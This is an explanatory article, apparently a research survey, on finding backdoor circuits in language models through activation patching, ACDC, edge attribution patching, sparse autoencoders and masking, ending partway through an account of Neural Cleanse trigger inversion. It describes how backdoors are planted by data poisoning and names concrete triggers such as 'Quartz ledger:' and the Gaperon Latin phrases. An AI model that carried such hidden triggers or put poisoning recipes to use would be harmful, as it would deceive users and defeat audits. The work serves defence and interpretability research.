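# Building contrastive inputs for circuit discovery when the backdoor trigger is unknown

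## Paired inputs in circuit discovery, and the defender who lacks the trigger

Circuit discovery is a set of methods for finding the parts of a neural network that produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Typically, a researcher runs the network on two nearly identical inputs, only one of which produces the behaviour, and traces the difference in output back to differences inside the network.

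Backdoors seem like a natural subject for this approach. An attacker creates a backdoor by training a model to produce a chosen behaviour when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and to work as usual otherwise. A defender who knew which components implement the backdoor could try to remove or monitor them. But finding them this way requires one of the two inputs to contain the trigger, which the attacker has every reason to keep secret.

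### A backdoor in a small language model

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small open models, among them the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, to answer questions about capital cities. Many of the questions include a guess from the user. For example, the user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it might be Quito. The ordinary training data teach the model to answer Lima anyway. In the poisoned version, one example in eight starts with a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and has the user's guess as its target answer, right or wrong. After training on the poisoned version, the model answers Lima to the plain question and Quito when "Quartz ledger:" precedes it.

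Here the trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the target behaviour is agreement with the user's guess. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which adding the trigger produces the target behaviour. Khilar measured it on 96 triggered prompts and treats a value near 1.00 as evidence of a working backdoor. On 96 prompts without the trigger, the models still answered about 88% correctly, so ordinary testing would not arouse suspicion. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads, splits it into four tokens, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences.

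*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the general form of a backdoor attack. An attacker picks a trigger t and a function g(x, t) that applies it to an input x, then trains the model on ordinary examples and on inputs g(x, t) paired with the attacker's chosen responses. A defender needs to know g as well as t, since knowing the words "Quartz ledger" isn't enough to build a triggered input without knowing that they go at the start of the prompt. In other backdoors, the trigger may be a patch of pixels or a topic that no fixed string of words captures.

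### The transformer as a graph

These language models are transformers, which maintain a vector called the residual stream at each token position and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the vector at each position independently. Both read from the residual stream and add their output back to it. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

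In Khilar's example, the trigger is at the beginning of the prompt and the answer comes at the end, so attention heads must carry some trace of the trigger forward. The final position is the natural place to look for that trace because it is the only one with access to the whole input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in its study of a planted trigger.

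Because every component adds to the same stream, every later component can read what an earlier one wrote. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output reaches another's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges even in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph claimed to produce a behaviour. Hanna and colleagues also require it to be minimal and faithful, meaning that one can corrupt every edge outside it without changing the behaviour.

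### Activation patching

To find out which components matter, researchers copy activations (the numbers a component outputs) from one run of the model into another. The two runs use a contrastive pair: a triggered input, which contains the trigger, and a control input, which is identical except for the trigger and should leave the backdoor inactive. For the Peru question, the control input could be the same prompt with "Quartz ledger:" replaced by a harmless phrase of the same length (four tokens), which keeps every later word at the same position in both runs.

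Papers on patching and papers on backdoors use "clean" in opposite senses. In patching papers, the clean input shows the behaviour being studied, and its partner is called "corrupted". In backdoor papers, a clean input lacks the trigger, and adding the trigger makes it "poisoned". When the behaviour being studied is the backdoor's, a patching paper's clean input is therefore what a backdoor paper would call poisoned. Work in both fields can use both senses. Kulumba and colleagues write of a clean pass that includes the trigger and, a page later, of clean prompts that lack it. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, call the input with the real trigger clean, but also contrast clean models with poisoned ones. Calling the input with the trigger the "triggered input" and its partner the "control input" avoids the ambiguity.

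Activation patching, in the form that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the triggered input and save the activations.
2. Run it on the control input and record the output.
3. Run it on the control input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved in the first run.

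If the third run moves the output towards the target behaviour, the component carried something that matters. To say how far the output moved one needs a number, and the usual choice is the logit difference (LD): the logit of the answer that the backdoor produces minus the logit of the ordinary answer. In the example, LD is the logit of "Quito" minus the logit of "Lima", measured just after the words "The answer is". Recovery then expresses the movement as a share of the whole gap between the two inputs:

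$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{control}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{control}}}$$

As an invented example, suppose that on the triggered input "Quito" has a logit of 14 and "Lima" 10, so LD is +4. On the control input "Quito" has 9 and "Lima" 11, so LD is −2, and the gap is 6. Patching one attention head from the triggered run into the control run raises LD to +1. Recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching this head closes half of the gap. A head whose patch leaves LD at −2 has a recovery of 0. Recovery is below 0 when a patch pushes the output away from the target, and above 1 when it pushes the output past its triggered level.

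Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons for using logits rather than probabilities. First, components add their contributions to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream, whereas the same contribution can shift a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Second, the logit difference cancels anything that raises both answers equally, such as a component that only detects that a city name should come next.

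They also warn of a false positive, which can be shown with the numbers above. Suppose a patch carries no information about the trigger and simply damages the model, so that both logits drop to 8. LD is then 0 and recovery is (0 + 2) / 6, or about 0.33, even though the "Quito" logit fell. Recovery rose only because the "Lima" logit fell further, which can be seen by looking at the two logits separately.

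### The two directions of patching

Copying a component's triggered activation into the control run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce the target behaviour when everything before it came from the control input. The reverse, noising, copies the component's control activation into the triggered run and tests whether the triggered activation is necessary for the behaviour.

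Denoising, which patches activations from the triggered run into the control run, and noising, which patches in the opposite direction, can identify very different components. Suppose one head detects "Quartz", another detects "ledger", and a third component switches the answer only when both words are detected. Noising finds both heads, because patching either one breaks the backdoor. Denoising finds neither, because patching one head into the control run still leaves the other word undetected. If instead either head alone is enough to switch the answer, denoising finds both heads and noising finds neither, because the unpatched head still switches the answer.

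The head with a recovery of 0.5 might be such a case. Suppose that overwriting it in the triggered run with its control value lowers LD only from +4 to +3.4, a tenth of the gap. The head can produce half of the effect by itself, but the effect hardly depends on it, presumably because other heads do the same work. A defender who deleted the head because of the first test would leave most of the backdoor's effect in place.

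Patching in either direction traces only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Swapping activations between them locates the components that deal with the person but misses any that represent "political leader", which is common to both prompts. In Khilar's model, the triggered input and the control input both contain the user's guess of Quito, so patching mostly misses the components that read the guess, even though the backdoor cannot work without them. It finds the components that detect the trigger and those that switch the answer. If the inputs also differ in some other way, patching finds the components that respond to that difference too, and the recovery score does not show that they are irrelevant.

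### ACDC

Patching one component at a time identifies the important components but doesn't show how they connect. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, trying to remove each node's incoming edges one by one. It removes an edge by running the model on the triggered input and replacing the value the edge carries with the value from the control run. It then measures how much further this moves the pruned model's output from the intact model's. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it restores the edge. A higher τ generally produces a smaller circuit.

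The distance measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary. Unlike the logit difference, it can be computed without specifying a target answer.

ACDC is a noising method that leaves each removed edge out while it tests the next. The circuit has to preserve the model's output on the triggered input, and activations from the control input replace whatever is cut. In GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. However, Conmy and colleagues also found their methods very sensitive to the choice of corrupted inputs. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly with activations from corrupted inputs, but with zeros instead it recovered the circuit perfectly for at least one of them.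 This is worrying for backdoors because the quality of the replacement activations depends on how well the control input matches a trigger that the defender may know only approximately.

### Edge attribution patching

ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. In edge attribution patching (EAP), the score of an edge e is

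$$\text{score}(e) = (e_{\text{control}} - e_{\text{triggered}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{\text{triggered}}$$

where L is the output metric, for instance the logit difference. The first factor is how much the edge's activation would change if one patched it. The second is the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to small changes in that activation on the triggered input. Their product is a straight-line prediction of what the patch would do. If an activation is 3 on the triggered input and 1 on the control input, and LD rises by 0.5 per unit, the score is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1: patching should lower LD by about 1. Two forward runs and one backward pass, the standard computation that yields all gradients at once, score every edge in the model. One averages the scores over many pairs and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values.

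EAP predicts the effects of patching only roughly. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the true effects and found an R² of only 0.27, with EAP overstating the effects about twofold. EAP still matched previously known circuits better than ACDC did overall. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a later study, plausibly attributes this success to the ranking of edges, which matters more here than the exact size of each score. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP for a first cut and ACDC on what remains.

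A worse problem arises when the metric is flat around the triggered input. The gradient is then near zero, so EAP scores an edge near zero even when replacing its activation outright would change the answer. A strong backdoor makes this likely when the metric is a probability, because the model is almost certain of "Quito" and a small change to any one activation barely changes that probability. With KL divergence, every edge scores zero, because the unpatched model's divergence from itself on the triggered input is zero, the lowest possible value, and the gradient at a minimum is zero.

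Hanna and colleagues repaired this with integrated gradients, in a variant called EAP-IG. It leaves the activation difference alone and replaces the single gradient with an average over m points on the straight line between the two inputs:

$$\text{score}(u, v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of the sending node u on the triggered and the control input, and the derivative is taken at the input of the receiving node v. Without a subscript, z and z′ are the embeddings of the two inputs, the vectors the model first turns their tokens into. With m = 5, the value Hanna and colleagues chose, the model processes blends that are one fifth triggered, two fifths triggered and so on up to the fully triggered input. Somewhere between the control and the triggered input, the output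 has to change from one answer to the other, and the gradient there is not zero.

EAP-IG therefore depends more on the pair than EAP does, because it uses the control input twice, once in the activation difference and again as the starting point of the line. The two inputs must also have the same number of tokens so that they can be blended position by position. On GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP on many of six tasks, though circuits from full activation patching were sometimes better than both. EAP-IG is generally the strongest automated method on the MIB benchmark for circuit discovery, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

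Newer techniques have not eliminated the need for paired inputs. Relevance patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes, replaces the gradient with a different backward signal but still multiplies it by the activation difference between the two inputs. A few methods need only one input. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes two of them, IBCircuit and CD-T, under the label "clean-only". "Clean" here has its patching sense, so the required input is the one that shows the behaviour, which for a backdoor is the input containing the trigger.

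### What the defender may know

Good input pairs can be hard to construct even when no trigger is hidden. *Beyond Patching* (2026) observes that they are feasible for tasks that follow a template and much harder for naturalistic behaviours. A backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase is close to a templated task if the defender knows the phrase. Papers on backdoors differ considerably in how much they assume the defender knows about the trigger, and this knowledge determines which pairs the defender can build.

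| The defender has | Triggered input | Control input | Output metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and target behaviour | Available | Available | Logit difference |
| Target behaviour only | Missing | Ordinary prompts, not yet matched | Logit difference |
| Neither | Missing | Ordinary prompts, not yet matched | No target answer to measure |
| Suspect model and clean reference, no trigger | Missing | Ordinary prompts, not yet matched | Depends on whether the target is known |

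The first row describes the easy case for a defender. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes a defender who can inspect the suspect model's weights and knows both the trigger and the rule for inserting it, but doesn't have the model as it was before poisoning. This defender can add the trigger to any prompt and observe how the model responds. Interpretability researchers who study backdoors they know about are in the same position.

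Contests and research on trigger recovery commonly assume that the defender knows only the target behaviour. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, in which the organisers fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 pairs of trigger and target string, gave participants all the target strings and asked for the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most recovered triggers did not match the originals. Qin, Hua and colleagues posed the same problem for triggers defined by meaning, such as the statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

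This defender knows which answer to look for and so can write down the logit difference. The defender also has any number of prompts on which the backdoor stays inactive, but still lacks both the triggered input and its exact control. A control input has to match a particular triggered input, and the defender cannot tell what that match should look like without knowing how many tokens the trigger has and where it goes.

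A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target does not know what misbehaviour to measure. For this situation, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that looks for leaked training examples and for unusual patterns in the model's outputs and attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) confirms that the scanner assumes no knowledge of either. Not knowing the target (the last column) is less serious than not knowing the trigger, because once a candidate trigger works, the defender can read the target behaviour off the model's output. Until then, KL divergence can replace the logit difference, though not in plain EAP.

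A defender could have a clean reference model in addition to any of the knowledge in the other rows. Khilar assumes an auditor who has the suspect model's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and at least five harmless fine-tunes of the same base. The auditor knows nothing about the trigger and may not run the suspect model. Patching requires running the model, so reading the weights can only be a first step that supplies a phrase to test later.

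The reference model cannot replace the control input when the trigger is unknown. If both models receive the same prompt without the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive in the suspect model, so comparing their internals reveals no change in behaviour to trace. Lasnier and colleagues object to comparing clean and poisoned models even when the trigger is known, because training on poisoned data alters much else in a network, and the comparison mixes those changes with the circuit that responds to the trigger.

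## How pairs are built when the trigger is known

A researcher who knows the trigger can make the triggered input by inserting the trigger into a prompt, but must still choose a control input. In one of the studies below, two reasonable controls gave recoveries of 1% and 47% for the same layer of the same model. Work with known triggers therefore shows how good a pair can be, and how much uncertainty remains even when the trigger doesn't have to be guessed.

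The most detailed studies use Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, each triggered by a phrase of three Latin words. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives the phrases as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". The first makes the model continue an English text in French, and the second makes it continue in German. Kulumba and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 98.9% for the French trigger in the 8B model.

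### Fake triggers as controls

Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the triggers have their own components or use the ones that normally set the output language. They took 1,000 English passages dating from after the models' training cutoff and split each into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation. Another language model translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

Each trigger has ten fake counterparts, also in Latin, with the same total number of tokens and the same number in each word. The triggered input is an English context followed by the real trigger, and the control input is the same context followed by a randomly chosen fake. There are ten because any single fake might have quirks, such as a word that looks French. The output metric is the log probability of the first token of the French or German continuation.

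They then patched one attention head at a time, replacing its output with its average output across all inputs containing the real trigger, rather than with its output from the matching triggered run. Averaging removes what is particular to one passage and keeps what the trigger contributes every time. This version of patching therefore needs a large set of working triggered inputs.

A second contrast leaves the trigger out. Here the two inputs have the same context in different languages, for example French and English, and the metric is again the probability of a French continuation. Heads that score highly in this test carry the output language in ordinary text. Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten heads from each test using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share x heads, the index is

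$$J = \frac{x}{20 - x}$$

Across the three model sizes and both triggers, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. In the 8B model, it was 0.33 for French (five heads) and 0.43 for German (six). For randomly chosen lists, the expected J is below 0.01, and the probability of sharing five or more heads is below one in a million. The triggers therefore seem to work largely by activating heads that the model already uses to choose a language.

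It is less clear whether the model needs those heads. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads, the models predicted German continuations much worse than when the same number of random heads were switched off. But the 8B and 24B models predicted French continuations about as well as before. The researchers think this is probably because so much of the training text was French that the models have several ways to produce it. Patching, a form of denoising, showed that these heads can push the model towards French. The ablation was closer to noising, and it suggests that the 8B and 24B models can predict French without them.

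To find where the model recognises the trigger, they patched the residual stream at each layer and each trigger token, this time using activations from the matching passage rather than an average. The information collects at the last trigger token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. The 1B model's German trigger was an exception, with the signal appearing first at an intermediate token and reaching the last one only around layer 12. This method requires a control with the same token layout because each measurement compares the same position in two runs.

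### The route from trigger to output

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model, numbered 0 to 31. They placed the trigger's nine tokens at the end of the prompt, and for the control run they replaced only those tokens' embeddings with random noise. They defined the logit difference as the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English tokens. Most experiments used 100 prompts with five noise samples each. They left out the German trigger because its results were inconsistent.

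The circuit they describe has three phases:

1. **Composition.** Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger tokens into the final position. The work is widely distributed: no head recovers more than about 3% of the gap by itself, and the ten strongest together recover 20–25%.
2. **Propagation.** The signal stays at the final position through the middle layers. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English by the residual stream, label much of this stretch as English.
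3. **Readout.** The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into French logits. Patching its output alone recovers about 62% of the gap.

Attention in layer 17 recovers 22%, though the amount varies widely between prompts. Lasnier and colleagues also found a head in layer 17 that responds to both triggers, which makes this result more credible. Kulumba and colleagues add the 62% and the 22% and attribute the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. But the early heads and the last MLP handle the same signal at different stages, so their recoveries overlap and can add up to more than 100%.

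The evidence for the propagation phase is also weaker than its description suggests. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French–English direction, but when they tried to measure this directly, they found no stable French–English direction after layer 5. A safer conclusion is that a search for French-looking activations would miss the trigger in those layers.

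They then tested whether the backdoor depends on the final position by replacing its value with the one from the control run, one layer at a time. This removed nearly all of the French shift at every layer they tested. That result was almost inevitable at the last layer, because the model computes the next token from that position alone. The earlier layers are more informative because the other eight trigger tokens were still intact there, yet later layers did not rebuild the signal from them.

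The location of this bottleneck depends partly on where the trigger is placed. In these prompts the last trigger token is also at the final position, whereas a trigger like "Quartz ledger:" comes at the start, far from the final position. Overwriting the bottleneck can also turn the model's output into nonsense, so it is not a ready-made repair.

### What each control holds constant

The two Gaperon circuit studies use five kinds of input without a working trigger. These inputs differ in what they preserve and in how much one has to know about the trigger to build them.

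| Input | Shared with the triggered input | Other differences | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | Prompt | Nine tokens shorter, so positions do not line up | None |
| Fake Latin trigger | Prompt, length, tokens per word, Latin wording | Few | Token layout and style |
| Scrambled trigger tokens | Prompt, length, the tokens themselves | Broken words | Exact tokens |
| Gaussian noise | Prompt, length | No readable text where the trigger was | Place and length |
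| Neutral words | Prompt, length, real words | Common English words instead of rare Latin ones | Place and length |

When the control is a fake trigger, both inputs contain a Latin phrase, so patching misses any component that responds to such phrases in general, even if the backdoor relies on it. Patching with neutral words as the control includes those components, but it may also include heads that respond only to foreign text, a real risk when the target behaviour is itself a change of language. The fake trigger suits a researcher who wants to know what distinguishes this exact phrase, while neutral words are a reasonable starting point for finding the wider set of components involved.

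Unusually, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the triggered input with a scrambled version as a control. They shuffled the trigger's nine tokens rather than its three words, because most reorderings of whole words still activate the backdoor. When they repeated the patching with the scrambled phrase, none of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 had a noticeable effect. The heads found earlier therefore respond to the arrangement of the tokens, not just their presence.

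Recovery is a poor measure for this placebo test because its denominator is small. The median logit difference was −0.5 for scrambled prompts and −0.9 for noise. With a gap of only 0.4, a random change of 0.2 would look like a 50% recovery, so Kulumba and colleagues reported the raw logit difference instead. Scrambling also does not switch the backdoor off completely, since the model still favoured French on 12% of scrambled prompts, compared with 98% of triggered ones.

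### Gaussian noise and neutral words

Noise is a common default in patching, but Kulumba and colleagues began to doubt it after reading the model's outputs. In six of ten cases, the control run produced degenerate text such as repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags. They repeated their main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger tokens with random common words such as "the" and "of".

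The two controls agreed within about three percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31, and for the last MLP. But at layer 3, restoring the final position recovered 1% of the gap with noise and 47% with neutral words.

The size of the gap explains only part of this. The median logit difference was about +5.5 on triggered inputs, −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with neutral words, so the gaps were 6.4 and 7.9. The 47% recovery in the neutral-word run means the patch raised the logit difference to roughly +1.3. If the patch had also reached +1.3 in the noise run, recovery there would have been (1.3 + 0.9) / 6.4, or about 34%. The actual recovery was 1%, which means the logit difference reached only about −0.8, so the same patch had a much smaller effect in the noise run.

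This happens because, after a patch at layer 3, the final position holds only part of the trigger signal, and the heads in layers 4 to 7 still read the trigger positions, which contain the control run's activations. Kulumba and colleagues argue that noise gives these heads incoherent input, so they cannot work normally. Their output to the final position then presumably drowns out the partial signal. Ordinary words interfere less, so more of the signal reaches the last MLP. By layer 7 the final position holds nearly the whole signal, so the contents of the other positions hardly matter.

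The paper's discussion of related work wrongly describes noise as inflating recovery in early layers. In the paper's own measurements, noise lowers recovery by 46 points at layer 3.

Kulumba and colleagues prefer neutral words because they leave the model working normally. But neutral words also lower the median logit difference, from −0.7 on prompts with no trigger to −2.4. If the two sets of prompts are comparable, about a fifth of the 7.9 gap comes from adding English words rather than from removing the trigger. Fake Latin triggers might avoid both problems, but neither team compared them with noise or neutral words on the same measurements.

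This gives a defender with an approximate trigger a rough standard. The triggered input should activate the backdoor on nearly every prompt, the control should match it token for token, and the main results should hold with a different control. Claims about early layers need the most care because they changed the most here, even though the trigger was exact.

### Replacing activations without a matched run

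Some studies skip the control run and replace a component's activation with an average or with zero. Lamparth and Reuel (2023) did this in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, which they describe as the first attempt to reverse-engineer a language model's backdoor. Their smallest models have three layers and learn from lists of words in which one positive word normally follows another. After the trigger, which is one particular positive word, the models switch to negative words.

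Lamparth and Reuel replaced each module's output on triggered inputs with its average over inputs without the trigger. They then measured what share of the ten most likely next words were negative. In the unaltered models, the share was 35% or 23%, depending on the training data. Replacing any one of the three MLPs reduced it to zero. Replacing the first attention module also reduced it to zero but made the output incoherent, so that result provides little evidence about the backdoor.

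They also tried ordinary activation patching, using a pair of positive words as the control for a positive word followed by the trigger. Patching any module removed almost all of the model's negativity, and they judged the results inconclusive. They suspect that the inserted activations disrupted the model too much. The choice of control may have contributed, because two positive words favour positive output, whereas an average over positive and negative inputs does not. Neutral English words cause a similar problem in Gaperon.

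Lamparth and Reuel concluded that early MLPs matter most, while Kulumba and colleagues emphasise early attention heads and the last MLP. Much of the difference may come from the triggers, because an MLP can recognise a one-word trigger at its own position but cannot gather nine tokens from nine positions. The models also differ greatly in size, and one backdoor came from fine-tuning or toy training while the other came from full pretraining.

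In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used no control activations. They set each attention head's output to zero on triggered inputs and scored the head by the average fall in the probability of the attacker's target. They then built a "backdoor vector" from the highest-scoring heads. Adding this vector to the model's activations strengthens the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor. Their *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* presents a later version of the framework.

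Zeroing a head avoids the need to find a matching phrase, but it removes everything the head does. A head that helps the model write fluent text in general could get a high score, because removing it also makes the model less likely to produce the target. Patching from a good control removes only the part of the head's output that changes with the trigger.

### Learning the circuit with a mask

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for whole circuits rather than scoring components separately. It uses gradient descent to learn two masks together, each a set of on–off switches, one per neuron, that determines which neurons to keep. One mask should leave a clean model that gives ordinary answers with or without the trigger, and the other should leave a small backdoor circuit that produces the target behaviour only when the trigger is present. A penalty discourages overlap between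 the two.

The experiments covered three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with the masks trained on 100 examples each time. The triggers were a three-word phrase at the start of the input, the characters "cf" at a random position, and a poetic style. For the phrase trigger in Llama, removing 0.42% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero on the kind of data used to plant the backdoor, and to 0.4% on other data. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. The backdoor with the poetic trigger was harder to remove. In Llama, the attack still succeeded on 15.2% of inputs of the kind used to plant the backdoor and on 30.1% of others.

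The circuit that could run the phrase backdoor on its own was larger, at about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. This is unsurprising because that circuit must include every part of the mechanism, while removing one part is enough to disable it.

A failed variant of the method shows why attack success rate is not enough to validate a circuit. Without one technical step in mask training, the attack success rate still fell to zero, but the score on the mathematics problems did too, because the whole model had stopped working.

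Masking zeroes neurons instead of copying activations between runs, so the two inputs can have different numbers of tokens. Masking can therefore be used to study a trigger such as poetic style, where the triggered input is a paraphrase and almost every word differs. But if the paraphrase also changes the meaning or drops a detail, the method cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of the trigger.

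### Features that detect the trigger and features that control the output

Even a good pair can lead to the wrong component if one looks only at differences in activation. Antoun and colleagues showed this in Gaperon using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. They compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 samples of training text without the trigger. The translation requests are a useful control because they also ask for French or German, so a feature that is active on both them and the triggered prompts probably represents the language or the task, not the trigger.

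Antoun and colleagues used an F1 score to rate how well each feature detected the trigger. The score combines the share of triggered prompts the feature catches with the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts, and a perfect detector scores 1. To test whether features controlled the language switch, they removed features on triggered prompts to see whether the switch stopped, then added features to ordinary prompts to see whether it started.

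| 8B model, layer 15, French | Best F1 | French after adding a feature | French on triggered prompts, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention SAE | 1.000 | 1% | 97% → 100% |
| Residual-stream SAE | 0.999 | 89% | 82% → 3% |

The attention feature identifies the trigger perfectly but barely affects the result. The residual-stream features can both start and stop the switch. In German, however, removing features lowered the rate of German output from 92% to zero, but adding one to ordinary prompts produced no German. These runs come from a search over many settings, so they show that such features exist but not how often an auditor would find one.

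The "before" figures come from triggered prompts run with the SAE in place and all its features intact. An SAE reproduces the model's activations imperfectly, so inserting it can suppress the backdoor even when no features are removed. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted a removal test only if the switch still happened at least half the time before they removed any features.

The study found features late in the network that accompany the outcome without causing it. At layer 31, the last layer, the leading candidates were highly active during French output and had large gradients, but removing them raised the rate of French from 71% to 77% instead of lowering it. Edge attribution patching relies on activation differences and gradients, so it might rank similar components highly, and its choices also need to be tested by direct intervention.

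### Findings that depend on the real trigger

These studies use the trigger at different points, and some of their results would be much easier than others to obtain without it. The easiest is the list of heads that carry the output language. Lasnier and colleagues obtained it from ordinary French and English text, so finding it requires only a suspicion that the backdoor switches the output language. In the 8B model, five or six of the ten heads on that list also carry the trigger. But Lasnier and colleagues needed the real trigger to discover this overlap, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

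The early part of the circuit is much harder to find. The evidence that heads in layers 3 to 7 assemble the trigger phrase comes from comparing runs with its tokens in the right order and in the wrong order. The fake triggers also copy the real trigger's token layout. Noise and neutral words have to match only its position and length, but they supply only the control input.

*Backdoor Attribution* and *SafeSeek* need triggered inputs throughout, and *SafeSeek* must also be able to insert the trigger into new examples during training. Lamparth and Reuel's method is a partial exception. It replaces a module with a simpler one built from the main directions in the module's activations. Building the replacement requires only that the trigger occur somewhere in the data, even if nobody knows which words it is. Checking whether the replacement preserved or removed the backdoor still requires triggered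 inputs.

Antoun and colleagues tested part of this problem by training SAEs on text with every trigger removed. At layer 15, some features could still make ordinary prompts continue in French 91% of the time, or in German 93% of the time. But with these SAEs in place and no features removed, the real triggers produced French only 16% of the time and never produced German. The SAEs had learned how the model switches language but did not preserve the path from the trigger to that switch. The test was still easier than a real audit, because the researchers used triggered prompts to select the features.

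## Neural Cleanse: recovering a trigger by optimisation

A defender who lacks the trigger can use the model to search for an input pattern that activates the suspected backdoor. This search, called trigger inversion, is easiest with images, because pixel values can change gradually and gradients show which changes bring the model closer to a given output. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced trigger inversion for image classifiers, and most later methods build on its method.

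Neural Cleanse assumes that the defender has the trained model and some correctly labelled images, but knows neither the trigger nor the label it leads to. In the paper's standard test case, the trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner that covers about 1% of the image, and the model gives any image with this square the attacker's chosen label. The worked example below uses one of the paper's classifiers, which sorts German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset into 43 classes.

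### The shortcut to the target label

A single patch that makes an ordinary traffic-sign classifier label every image "stop sign" will probably have to be large, because it has to outweigh whatever identifies each of the other 42 signs. If the model has a backdoor that leads to "stop sign", the attacker's small square is enough. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut from every other label to the target.

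Let δᵢ be the size of the smallest patch that makes the model give every image the label i, let t be the attacker's target label, and let |T| be the size of the trigger. Then

$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i$$

The bound δₜ ≤ |T| holds for any trigger that sends every image to label t, because δₜ is the size of the smallest patch that does so. The claim that |T| is far smaller than the patches for other labels is an assumption. It depends on attackers keeping their triggers small to avoid notice, and on the other labels having no shortcuts.

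### The objective

To search for the smallest patch, Wang and colleagues describe it with two arrays. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image there. Stamping the patch on an image x gives

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the image stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern covers it completely. A pixel of brightness 100 with a mask value of 0.25 and a pattern brightness of 200 becomes 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 200 = 125. Real triggers in this literature mostly have masks of zeros and ones, but a mask with values in between has a gradient, so an optimiser can adjust it in small steps.

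For a suspected target label yₜ, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

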